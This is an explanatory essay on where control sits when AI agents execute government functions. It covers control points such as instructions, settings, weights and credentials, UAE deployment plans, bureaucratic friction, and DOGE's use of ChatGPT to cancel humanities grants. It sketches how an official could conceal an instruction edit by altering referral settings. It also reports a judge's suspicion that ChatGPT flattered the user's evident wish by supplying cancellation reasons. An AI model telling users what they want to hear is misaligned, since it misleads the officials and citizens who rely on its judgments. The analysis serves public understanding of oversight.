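# Where control sits when AI agents execute a government function

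## What it means for AI agents to run a government function

Government agencies have used software for decades, but in most of them a person still decides each case, or at least signs the decision. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools, unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers questions. An AI-executed function is a government task in which agents make and carry out most of the individual decisions, while people set up and supervise the system. Deciding benefit claims, auditing taxes and scoring bids for public contracts are candidates.

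The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, has a new working group on the subject. The OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), which gives the views of the group's members and not those of the organisation, describes systems in which several agents divide up a task, co-ordinate and keep working for long periods with minimal human supervision. A person sets the goal and the boundaries but no longer directs each step. The group's members expect this to bring governments real value, but think the technology is developing faster than the arrangements for governing it.

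Some of the shift in control began long before agents. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes: systems whose rules programmers write by hand, two kinds of system that learn their rules from data, general-purpose models, and agents. The hand-coded class includes the benefit platforms of several US states, such as Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, where caseworkers often review a sample of the results before they become final. Platforms like these had already moved discretion (an official's freedom to choose how, or whether, to apply a rule in a particular case) out of individual offices and into code. General-purpose models moved part of the control outside the agency, since an outside company usually trains them and often runs them on its own cloud. Both changes apply to an agent built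 on such a model, which can also release the payment, send the letter and close the file.

### One claim, decided twice

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a warehouse worker loses her job and claims unemployment benefit. Her former employer says she resigned, but she says he cut her shifts until she had none left.

In a human-staffed agency, an intake clerk checks the claimant's identity and that her form is complete. A caseworker pulls her wage record, phones the employer and judges whether leaving the job under those conditions counts as resigning. A supervisor reads the file, or perhaps only one file in ten, and may send it back. A payments officer releases the money. If the agency refuses the claim, she can appeal, and someone who had no part in the refusal reviews it. Agencies differ in the details, and many have automated a stage or two. Still, up to five people handle this one claim,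 any of them may notice a problem, and other caseworkers handle the next thousand claims.

The AI-executed version below is based on how developers generally build agents, not on a working agency. Rystrøm and colleagues call agentic systems in government "still in their infancy". Their best example is Bürokratt, an Estonian government chatbot that its developers are upgrading to query state databases on its own.

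A claim arrives through a web form, and software assigns it to an agent. The agent first fetches the claimant's identity records, wage history and employer's statement. These records are the first control point, a part of the system through which someone can change what the agents decide or do. The agent has nothing else to go on, such as how the employer sounds on the phone. Anyone who can alter a record, or choose which database counts as correct, can change the outcome without changing the AI.

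Next the software loads two things that are the same for every claimant. The first is the system instructions, a standing text that sets out the model's role and rules. It might include an instruction to treat a cut in hours of more than half as a dismissal. Unless someone has built it a memory, the model retains nothing from earlier claims, so the software supplies this text again for each one, and any edit applies from the next claim onwards. The second is the policy configuration, the settings around the model, such as thresholds, eligibility rules, permitted actions and which cases go to a person. Even a short setting can have a large effect. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits to anyone out of work for more than six months, which looks neutral but may exclude women who have taken maternity leave.

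The model then takes in the instructions and the records together as one input and produces a next step, which may be a request for another document, a referral to a person or a decision. This step depends on the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how it responds. Whoever can swap the model for another, or change its weights through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), can change how it handles the same claim under the same instructions. This control point is harder to check than the earlier ones because even experts cannot find the reasons for a decision by reading a large model's weights, the way an auditor can read an instruction. They have to test the model's behaviour from outside. They can also ask the model to explain itself, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that the explanation may not reflect the real basis of the decision.

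The model cannot move money by itself. It sends a request to a tool, which is ordinary software with access to the payment system. The tool checks whether the agent has permission, then makes or refuses the payment. Other software logs what happened. Administrator credentials are the accounts and keys that let their owner change permissions, settings, data or logs. Their owner might expand what the agent may do, or delete the log entry that an appeal body would later need. In practice, these credentials also give control over most of the earlier steps, because the same kind of account controls access to their settings and records.

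Two control points, hosting and the update pipeline, never appear as steps in her claim. Hosting means running the servers and cloud services that run the agents and store their data, and whoever does it can at least switch the function off. The update pipeline is the series of steps by which a new model version, instruction or piece of software reaches the running system. Changes arrive through it between claims, so one made on Tuesday night is already part of how the agency decides claims on Wednesday.

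The policy configuration determines who hears the warehouse worker's appeal. If a person hears it, the process keeps one of the human judgments it had when people staffed the agency. If a second agent with the same model and instructions hears it, the second review will miss much of what the first one missed.

A few people can gain control of an agency through its AI agents without any of the agents malfunctioning. For example, an agent may correctly apply a threshold that somebody changed the night before. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about a different problem, that of people losing control of AI systems. It uses a safety engineering method that treats an organisation as a control structure and looks for the places where control can fail. Applying this method to organisations that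 contain AI, the paper stresses that an AI may operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to harm.

### Who could, who must, who can refuse

A holder is anyone who can in practice use a control point, whether or not the law allows it. An engineer at the supplier may be a holder, and so may a contractor whose old password still works. A minister might not be one if she can order an edit to the agents' instructions but has no account to make it herself, because she then needs at least one person with an account to make it for her.

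It is tempting to ask how many holders a control point has and leave it there, but that number answers only one of three separate questions. How many people could use the point alone? How many must act together to bring about a given change? And how many would have to refuse in order to stop it? The smallest set of people who can bring about the change if they act together is the sufficient group. A blocking group is a set of people whose refusal is enough to stop it, and the useful figure is the size of the smallest one. Suppose that five administrators have access to the system instructions, and that nobody else can change them:

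| Rule for editing the instructions | Could act alone | Smallest sufficient group | Smallest blocking group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one of the five may edit | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Any two of the five must approve | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Under the one-person rule, any one of the five administrators can make the edit, so all five must refuse to prevent it. Power is therefore less widely spread than it looks. The two-person rule helps, though perhaps less than one would expect, because an official who wants the change needs only two willing administrators and can get it even if the other three refuse.

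Each of these numbers applies to a particular change, not to the whole agency. In the staffed agency, one caseworker and an inattentive supervisor are enough to wrongly refuse the warehouse worker, but wrongly refusing everyone in her position requires most of the caseworkers who handle such claims to co-operate. In the AI-executed function, one edit may be enough for either. The wider change can even be easier, because someone can write a general instruction without knowing who she is. Where several control points can each produce the same change, the most weakly guarded one determines the number.

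### How far governments have gone

Albania has given an AI system called Diella the title of minister, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the broadest plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". He said the UAE would be the first government to deploy agents so widely. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and chair of the Presidential Court, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out. The government will judge ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt the technology, which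 gives them a reason to move quickly and perhaps to describe modest tools in ambitious terms.

At the same meeting, the Cabinet passed two data policies that drew less attention. One makes digital records the official source of core data for government services. The other has agencies collect data once and share it. Both are sensible ways to spare people paperwork, but with them a single altered record could affect decisions at many agencies, which makes input data a more important control point.

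At a review in May, the project still aimed for models that execute tasks and make decisions independently, but the team was identifying requirements, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. That month the UAE Cabinet also approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* says each ministry and federal entity was to form a team under its own minister or head.

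The first four agents were introduced at a retreat for more than 400 ministers, officials and media representatives, also in May. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent "supports procurement teams", the tax audit agent improves data verification and review, and the "customer happiness" agent gives service staff faster access to information. The technical support agent manages IT services and assists technical teams. It seems to be the most independent of the four, but it makes no decisions about citizens. The largest deployment reported at the retreat was at ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which has more than 115 agents in functions such as human resources, finance and auditing. This is corporate administration, which is quite different from ruling on a benefit claim.

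By August the project had a motto, "Human leads, AI enables", which the news agency ANI quoted in *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026), its report on a workshop for federal officials. The motto fits poorly with the April language about autonomous decisions. In September the ministerial council for AI reviewed the first phase, which, according to Aletihad's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026), had been spent building capabilities, surveying government services and setting priorities. The ministries' projects were to launch in the next phase. The Cabinet acquired its own AI system the same month, the Cabinet AI Advisor, though the Dubai Media Office presented it as support for decision-making.

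The most recent steps came in late November 2026, when the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared platform that will give federal bodies models and tools. Two days later, the government named 17 companies and other partners that will supply the platform. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) lists the targets, which include halving the time government operations take and running at least 90% of agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. The Cabinet also approved Mira, which *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (Gulf News, 2026) describes as a concierge agent for government services. Mira will be available to the public from March 2027, according to *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026).

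Eight months into a two-year plan, the UAE has announced targets, a chain of command, a training programme, a platform and four agents that mostly assist staff. None of these announcements describes a federal service in which agents decide most cases and people only supervise. The claim that such a service would be easier for a few people to steer is therefore an inference from how agents work, and it cannot yet be tested in the UAE.

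FedAI may affect where control sits more than the 50% target does. If ministries build their agents on one platform and share components, the people who administer that platform could hold control points for many ministries at once, whereas today each ministry has its own staff and systems. Whether they do depends on how the government divides the administrator credentials, which it can still decide.

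## How the many officials in a human-staffed agency limit its leaders

Suppose a minister wants to punish a town that voted against her party, and orders the unemployment agency to refuse every claim from workers laid off there. In a human-staffed agency, she needs dozens of caseworkers, supervisors and payments officers to carry out the order, and each of them can obstruct it.

The most open way to resist an order is to refuse it, but an official who does so may lose her job. Delay is safer. A caseworker can leave the town's files at the bottom of the pile, or keep asking for clarification until the minister loses interest or leaves office. She can also reinterpret the order, for instance by deciding that it covers only one employer. A manager can ask the agency's lawyers whether the order is legal, and if they say in writing that it isn't, everyone below takes a greater risk by complying.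 Resigning leaves one fewer person to carry out the order and may embarrass the minister, although it also frees a post for someone more willing. An official can also disclose the order to a journalist, a legislator or a court.

Disclosure needs fewer people than the other methods, because a single official can make an order public. A caseworker who deliberately works slowly protects only the claimants whose files she holds, and stopping the order altogether takes a group large enough to block it, which may be most of the office. Everyone whose help the minister needs could reveal the order, so an agency that needs fewer people to carry it out also has fewer people who could reveal it.

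### What officials do with their discretion

Many officials change policy in practice without meaning to resist anyone. The American political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) builds on that account. Lipsky's street-level bureaucrats are public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. They have too many cases, and the rules do not quite fit those cases, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy, whatever the legislature or the agency's leaders intended.

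The Dutch student grants office worked this way before it had computers. Its officials knew most of the students, phoned some of them to ask how they were doing, and estimated the incomes of parents who ran shops and kept poor accounts. They also gave young women less than young men because the women could sew their own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

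The political theorist Bernardo Zacka sees a safeguard in some of this unevenness. According to *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025), he argues that officials' differences in moral outlook correct and complement one another. For example, one caseworker goes strictly by the rules while another looks at the claimant's circumstances. With enough different officials, there is a fair chance that somebody will question or report a bad instruction.

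Still, officials mostly do as they are told. Max Weber, the German sociologist whose model of bureaucracy Schmitz and Bryson start from, thought the ideal civil servant would carry out a superior's order as if he agreed with it. Christopher Hood and Martin Lodge later described a "public service bargain", in which officials give up some freedom of action in return for secure jobs and little personal blame. Job security makes it safer for officials to object to an order, but facing little blame also makes it easier for them to comply.

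John Brehm and Scott Gates found in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997) that the behaviour of American public employees depends more on their own preferences and those of their colleagues than on supervision. Rosemary O'Leary's *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006) collects cases of what she calls guerrilla government, in which career officials work against their superiors' wishes, often in secret. If Brehm and Gates are right, a leader who wants an agency to do something its staff find repugnant has to change the staff, which takes time and attracts attention.

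### Berlin, March 1920

In early 1920 the German government was disbanding the Freikorps, volunteer paramilitary units, to meet the Treaty of Versailles's limits on its forces. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, and Wolfgang Kapp, who ran the agricultural credit banks of East Prussia, decided to overthrow the government. On the morning of 13 March, after the army's commanders had declined to fight them, some 5,000 men of the Ehrhardt Brigade, a Freikorps unit, occupied the government quarter. President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers had already left the city, and the Social Democrats among them had called for a general strike.

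Arnold Brecht, an official who had stayed behind in the Chancellery, later described that morning in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)* (Brecht, 1966). He remembered how bare the first decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man then came into his office with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked whether he would work for the new chancellor. Brecht answered that he knew only Chancellor Bauer and had sworn to uphold the constitution. The man pointed out that Brecht had also sworn an oath to the Kaiser and had gone on to work for Ebert. Brecht replied that the lawful chancellor of the time had told officials to work for Ebert, but nobody with authority had told them to work for Kapp, and he left with the stamps in his pocket.

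When Wolfgang Kapp tried to seize power in Germany in March 1920, most officials of the national and Prussian governments refused to serve him. The central bank also refused to pay the rebel soldiers, according to *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021), a German history of the general strike against the putsch. The strike began in Berlin on Sunday 14 March and spread across the country the next day, when 12 million people stopped work. Trains and trams stood still, and there was no post, telephone service or newspaper. Kapp gave up on 17 March.

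Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the coup's failure. Brecht divides it equally among the shallowness of the venture, the resistance of the workers and the loyalty of most state secretaries, the senior officials of the ministries. GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, names the officials and the strikers without ranking them. Schneider mainly credits the strike, which in his view left Kapp's government unable to act, and gives the officials only a couple of sentences. Brecht was one of the officials and Schneider used to run a labour movement archive, and each favours the side he was close to. The two causes also overlap, because many civil servants joined the strike and their federation endorsed it on 16 March. The strike probably did more to end the coup, but the officials' refusal came first and left Kapp without a working government even on the Saturday,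 before the strike had taken hold.

A small group of officials can block a leader even in a country that has hundreds of thousands of them. Kapp could not replace the central bank as easily as he could replace a clerk, so the people there who refused him could withhold a whole brigade's pay. Brecht's stamps had a similar purpose on a smaller scale.

This refusal had limits. In the eastern provinces a significant number of officials sided with Kapp, and Prussia later removed 88 district heads and six higher officials for being ready to follow him. Brecht thought that his colleagues had faced an easy choice in 1920, because the coup was directed against the constitutional president. In 1932 and 1933 the president himself appointed Franz von Papen and then Adolf Hitler as chancellor. Most ministry officials again supported the president, and Hitler's government dismissed Brecht within days.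 The officials seem to have cared more about who had the right to give orders than about what the orders were for. Officials are therefore a stronger check on a usurper than on a leader who takes office lawfully and then abuses it.

### One president and nearly three million employees

Kapp lacked legal authority, but officials can also frustrate a leader who has it. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by an American law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, starts from this point. It discusses unitary executive theory, the view that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to control everyone who exercises it. Lawyers have mostly argued over whether a president may dismiss subordinates at will. Rozenshtein considers that question secondary because "the real constraint on presidential power has always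 been practical, not constitutional".

Nearly 3 million people work for the executive branch, in about 400 agencies. No president can keep track of what they all do. Employees may delay a directive, misread it, quietly resist it or never learn what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen.

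Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit. Leaders could use a model to read officials' emails and memos for signs of dissent. They could also train a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", to predict the president's preferences from his speeches, orders and social media posts, and then make officials clear their decisions with it. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could also predict his view on a wetlands permit or an organic food label. To keep it accurate, White House staff would periodically show the president a sample of its decisions and feed his corrections back into it.

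His argument comes closest to an AI-executed function in a later conversation with another law professor (Goldsmith, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Rozenshtein guesses that 99% of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as social security and immigration claims. A president might want to automate that work because he could then control it centrally. Rozenshtein says it would not be hard to build a model that scored every asylum application, and that one president could set it to reject everyone while the next set it to accept everyone. Carrying out either policy might then require only the few people who can change that setting, instead of most of the asylum officers, unless the AI itself refused.

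So far there is little evidence of anything like this. Rozenshtein's real example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the second Trump administration, which he says used an AI model from Meta to sort federal employees' replies to mass emails. In the conversation with Goldsmith, he says he relies on press reports and does not know how far the effort got. Sorting emails is also a much more limited use of AI than directing decisions.

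Goldsmith doubts that a model could learn preferences that keep changing. His example is a US attack on a boat in September 2025, part of a campaign of strikes off Venezuela. A commander ordered a second strike, and Donald Trump later said he would not have wanted it. Goldsmith asks whether a model could have known that beforehand. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable and that a model would help least with such prominent decisions. He expects a model to matter most far down the hierarchy, where nobody close to the president is watching, and he asks only that it follow the president's wishes better than the present officials do.

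Goldsmith also points out that officials learn things in their discussions that the president does not know, so a sensible president would still delegate, perhaps to several models trained on the judgment of people he trusts. He is very sceptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein settles for a weaker claim that is much easier to defend. He says AI is the latest in a line of technologies, such as Abraham Lincoln's telegraph, that have strengthened presidents, and that even a 10% more powerful executive would be a very big change.

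DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, agrees in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that AI could concentrate presidential power, but thinks the larger effect will come from information moving up to the president, not from the president's preferences moving down. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on agents for each department or task, has access to classified and ordinary government data, and advises the president directly. He considers it inevitable because company executives and the president's own subordinates already use such tools. Few rules would restrain it, since most limits on federal AI use come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president. The remaining limits would be constitutional protections against unreasonable searches, the law on presidential records, any conditions Congress attached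 to funding, and perhaps a duty on the president to exercise independent judgment.

If DiNapoli is right, officials would still carry out the orders, but a president with this model might notice within days if they delayed or deliberately misread them. Those tactics work best when they go unnoticed. Officials could still refuse openly, resign or go to the press. Rozenshtein's model would also take over some of the deciding.

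### The democratic case for tighter control

Rozenshtein suggests that bureaucratic friction may be "a feature, not a bug", because it protects citizens from tyranny. History only partly supports this. In 1933 officials mostly obeyed, and the new government could replace those it did not trust. Leaders can also bypass an agency's staff. Goldsmith describes DOGE as an attempt to do this, with people from the White House going into an agency, extracting information and enabling the White House to impose its orders.

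Friction also obstructs leaders who are doing nothing wrong. As Goldsmith notes, voters choose the president but not the bureaucracy. An official who stalls a lawful policy because she dislikes it is overruling those voters. Officials can also mistreat citizens. The economist Friedrich Hayek feared that the welfare state would leave citizens helpless before an uncontrollable mass of officials, and the young women whom the Dutch grants office underpaid are an example. Software at least would not judge applicants by whether an official saw them arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when software fully supported them. Most of the errors came where software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too much.

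Goldsmith asks why the result should be called a dictatorship if the president is elected and the AI obeys the law. Rozenshtein answers that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably follow the law, and that Congress may be unable or unwilling to require it. He also suggests that anyone who likes the idea should imagine the other party holding the same power.

Schmitz and Bryson describe the conflict as one between two purposes of a bureaucracy, which are to carry out faithfully what elected representatives decide and to keep the state stable over the long term. They call the second purpose stewardship. Measures that make an agency more responsive can weaken its stewardship. They cite the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argues that widespread use of AI systems with the same disposition would endanger the moral variety that Zacka values. But they do not think the damage is inevitable,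 because an agency that serves both purposes badly can improve at one without getting worse at the other. They want AI to serve as a tool within clear lines of human responsibility.

Some kinds of friction hinder elected leaders' lawful policies more than others. Delay hurts a lawful policy as much as an unlawful one. Legal review and disclosure are more likely to stop the unlawful one, because a lawful order can usually survive a lawyer's opinion or a newspaper story, while the order to refuse every claim from a disloyal town probably could not. A government could therefore direct its agencies more tightly and still keep much of the protection against unlawful orders, as long as enough people saw each important order and could safely object to it.

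### Discretion moved to the system designers first

Some agencies had lost much of the friction decades before anyone proposed a presidential model. The Dutch student grants office installed its first computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But Bovens and Zouridis observed that automating one step means standardising the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than press a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a 1986 law completed the change, clerks typed in the forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. About ten years later, students were beginning to enter the data themselves, and the clerks were gradually disappearing too.

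Dutch traffic fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a speeding driver might face a police officer, then a prosecutor, then a judge. The officer could let him off with a warning, and the prosecutor could drop the case. Under the new system a camera recorded the offence and a central computer sent the fine. Even proof that a road sign had been missing no longer reduced the fine.

Bovens and Zouridis call such agencies system-level bureaucracies. Discretion there had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decided what vague terms in the law would mean in code. For example, the designers of the student grants system built in one reading of the rules on travel expenses. It applied to every student, and a court later rejected it. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to check such choices and agencies to publish their decision rules online.

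*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that by 2014 computers made 77% of decisions on Dutch child benefit and decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Researchers disagree on how completely discretion had moved away from front-line staff. One study it cites found that inspectors behaved strategically to protect their freedom of judgment. Another found that front-line staff still interpreted cases but that computerisation hid this, partly by reducing their personal contact with managers and lawyers. Ministers and top managers also formally kept control, since software engineers needed their approval for any new application or link between databases.

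AI agents continue this shift and could extend it to the cases that the older systems left to people. Dutch civil servants still handled child benefit claims and tax returns when the system flagged a risk of fraud, data were missing, or the law was too complicated to turn into code. A model that can read letters and weigh circumstances might take over many of these cases, and the agency would then need fewer of the officials who could still object.

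Old software also slowed leaders down by accident. In both Dutch systems, years of additions had made the decision rules almost impossible to trace, even for IT experts. A minister who wanted different outcomes therefore needed programmers and a long time, whereas editing an AI agent's system instructions takes minutes.

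## Written instructions and policy settings

Editing an agent's instructions takes minutes because an editor only has to rewrite a line of text that the software already sends to the model with every claim. The model's weights stay the same, and changing them would take training data, computing power and people who know how to use both.

Policy settings work more mechanically than written instructions. A threshold is usually stored in a settings file or a database, and ordinary software compares it with a number from the claim. Because the software applies the threshold exactly, someone who changes it can work out beforehand which claims will be decided differently. Changes to a written instruction have to be tested, because a model interprets the wording and may read it differently in two similar claims. The agency can run last month's claims through the new wording and compare the results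 without sending anybody a letter.

A manager in a human-staffed agency can also send every caseworker new instructions in one morning, but the caseworkers have to read, interpret and apply them, so they all learn of the change. When AI agents do the work, the only people who need to see the new instructions are those who write them and, if the agency requires approval, those who approve them.

### One changed phrase and 450 refusals

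The warehouse worker's agency had an instruction to treat a cut in hours of more than half as a dismissal. Suppose the agency receives 10,000 claims a month, and 1,200 of them come from people who left a job after their employer cut their hours. Somebody changes "half" to "three quarters". With hypothetical but plausible numbers, the 1,200 claims come out like this:

| Cut in the claimant's hours | Claims a month | Result under "more than half" | Result under "more than three quarters" |
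| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 50% | 500 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Over 50%, up to 60% | 150 | Pay | Refuse |
| Over 60%, up to 75% | 300 | Pay | Refuse |
| Over 75% | 250 | Pay | Pay |

The agency used to pay 700 of these claims a month and now pays 250, so 450 people lose their benefit each month, or 5,400 a year. The outcomes of the other 9,550 monthly claims don't change, so the overall approval rate falls by only 4.5 percentage points, which a busy manager might attribute to a change in who is applying.

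If 40 caseworkers handled the same 1,200 claims, each would see about 30 a month and would have to refuse about 11 that they used to approve. If half of the caseworkers ignored the new test, roughly 225 of the 450 claimants would still get their money. When one model decides every claim, the edit affects all 450 claimants unless the model misreads it.

A changed definition can do the same thing less visibly. The instructions have to specify the period over which the agent measures the cut. Suppose the agent compares a claimant's last month at work with her average over the past year, and somebody edits the instructions so that it compares her last month with the month before it instead. The warehouse worker's employer took her shifts away a few at a time, so the cut in any one month was small, and the agent now treats her as having resigned. An edit like this looks like a technical clarification,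 and a reviewer could easily approve it without noticing whom it affects.

The settings can also expose an edit to the instructions. For example, the policy configuration might send every claim with a cut of 40% to 60% to a caseworker, because those are the borderline ones. If the instructions then changed from "half" to "three quarters", 150 claims a month would reach her with a recommendation to refuse, although the same facts led to payment the month before. She would probably ask why. Anyone who wants to hide the change must therefore alter the referral setting too, and if different people control the setting and the instructions, hiding it takes at least two people.

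### What an edit cannot do

Editing the instructions or settings changes what the agent tries to do, but the rest of the system still limits what it can do. If the payment tool rejects anything above a certain sum, an instruction to pay more has no effect until someone with administrator credentials changes the tool's permissions. An instruction also cannot supply facts that the agency does not have. The minister who wanted to punish a disloyal town could have an agent refuse everyone with an address there, because claim forms contain addresses, but not everyone who voted against her, because the agency has no record of votes. An agent told to do the latter might ignore the instruction, or it might guess how people voted from something like the union dues on a payslip.

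The model may also fail to follow the new text. Instructions can be vague or contradict other lines that nobody remembered to change, and some trained behaviour persists whatever the instructions say. An openly abusive line is the most likely to be refused by a model or leaked by staff, so a careful minister would avoid naming the town. She could have someone test a dozen wordings on past claims and choose one that falls mostly on the town's main employer, such as a stricter standard of evidence for seasonal food-processing work. Caseworkers who knew the region might recognise the pattern, but a model that sees one claim at a time is unlikely to.

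An edit does not change decisions already made, though whoever made it could have the agents reopen old claims, which they would process much faster than office staff could. The edit does not change the law either. Claimants can appeal, and a tribunal that applies the law correctly will overturn bad refusals. But an ordinary appeal corrects only one claim. To undo all 450 refusals at once, a court has to see the instruction itself, so somebody must first learn that it exists.

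### The argument about a single prompt change

In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) warn that AI could reduce the friction Rozenshtein describes. Civil servants keep government stable because there are many of them and they serve for a long time. Replacing tens of thousands of them is a huge undertaking, but if AI did their work, a leader would only have to swap one system for another or modify its rules.

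One paper gives three examples. A government could turn an automated welfare programme against one group "with a single prompt change", tell an immigration agency whom to investigate first, or tell a regulator to ignore a particular company. A prompt is any text given to a model, including system instructions. Sparing one company would be easier than favouring a social group, because it takes a single line naming the company, while favouring a group requires records of who belongs to it, or a good substitute for them.

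Schneier and Sanders accept that the same property could help democracy by letting a newly elected government carry out its programme quickly. They also think public institutions could build such systems gradually and openly, and they point to Singapore's public AI models and Canada's disclosure of how its government uses AI. But they worry about what happens when an authoritarian inherits the controls.

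The argument is sound about the mechanism, as the 450 refusals illustrate, but it overstates executives' power to change what government does by calling it "unilateral authority". A president who can order an edit still needs somebody to make it, and the number of people required depends on the agency's approval process. The argument also describes a government that has replaced most of its staff with AI, which no government has done. Within weeks of the essay, however, DOGE employees were using written prompts to sort grants and contracts at two federal agencies.

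### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency, funds research, teaching and public programmes in subjects such as history and philosophy. Federal judge Colleen McMahon described its usual process for deciding on grants in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). Panels of outside experts review an application, the staff make a recommendation, a council of 26 private citizens reviews it, and the chair makes the final decision. The law normally requires the chair to wait for the council's recommendation, except on some small grants. Adam Wolfson, who has worked at the endowment for about 20 years and has been its acting chair, testified that chairs follow that recommendation more than 90% of the time. He could remember the endowment ending only "a couple" of grants it had already awarded, and in those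 cases the recipient had broken the terms.

In early 2025, after President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), the endowment's staff reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021. They rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". Michael McDonald, the acting chair at the time, testified that the review was meant to find grants the endowment might terminate. This first step did not itself end any grant.

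Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the endowment's leaders on 12 March. According to McMahon, both were in their twenties and neither had worked in government or with grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The two men started from the staff's spreadsheet and did not read the applications. For each grant the staff had marked "not applicable", Fox then entered the short description into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no and an explanation of less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and he testified that he did not know how it interpreted the term.

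The words "at all" in Fox's prompt acted as a low threshold, since almost anything about people or culture relates in some way to diversity or inclusion. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes, a new edition of ancient Roman laws, the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and recordings of Boston Pops concerts. It also answered yes for a whaling museum, whose description included the word "inclusive". McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel, and supplied them. Nobody tested that, and the wording alone may explain the answers. If Fox had asked whether DEI was the main purpose of each project, many of the answers would probably have been different.

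Fox combined these answers with the staff's ratings and gave McDonald the lists without telling him that ChatGPT had written the reasons. On 1 April McDonald replied that there was no justification for cancelling grants whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. They put about 1,477 grants on their cancellation lists and spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million in total. Its employees drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside the endowment.

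Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". This kind of delay has often frustrated leaders of human-staffed agencies. Fox had also told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh admitted that this was a tactic and that no such pressure had come from the White House.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government. She found that the terminations violated the First Amendment by punishing grantees for a viewpoint, that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, had classified projects by viewpoint. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had kept because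 he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for cutting it. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had ended solely because it had marked them as related to DEI.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations and not to give the money to anyone else. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that the government appealed on 6 July to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, and the case was still open in late August. Another appeals court, in a case about grants to University of California researchers, had found that similar cuts, including some by the NEH, probably violated the First Amendment. McMahon relied on that decision when she treated DEI as a viewpoint. The Dispute Index's *Supreme Court turns away Trump appeal on UC research grant cuts* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined on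 16 November to hear the government's appeal in the California case. The refusal leaves the California decision in place but does not bind the Second Circuit.

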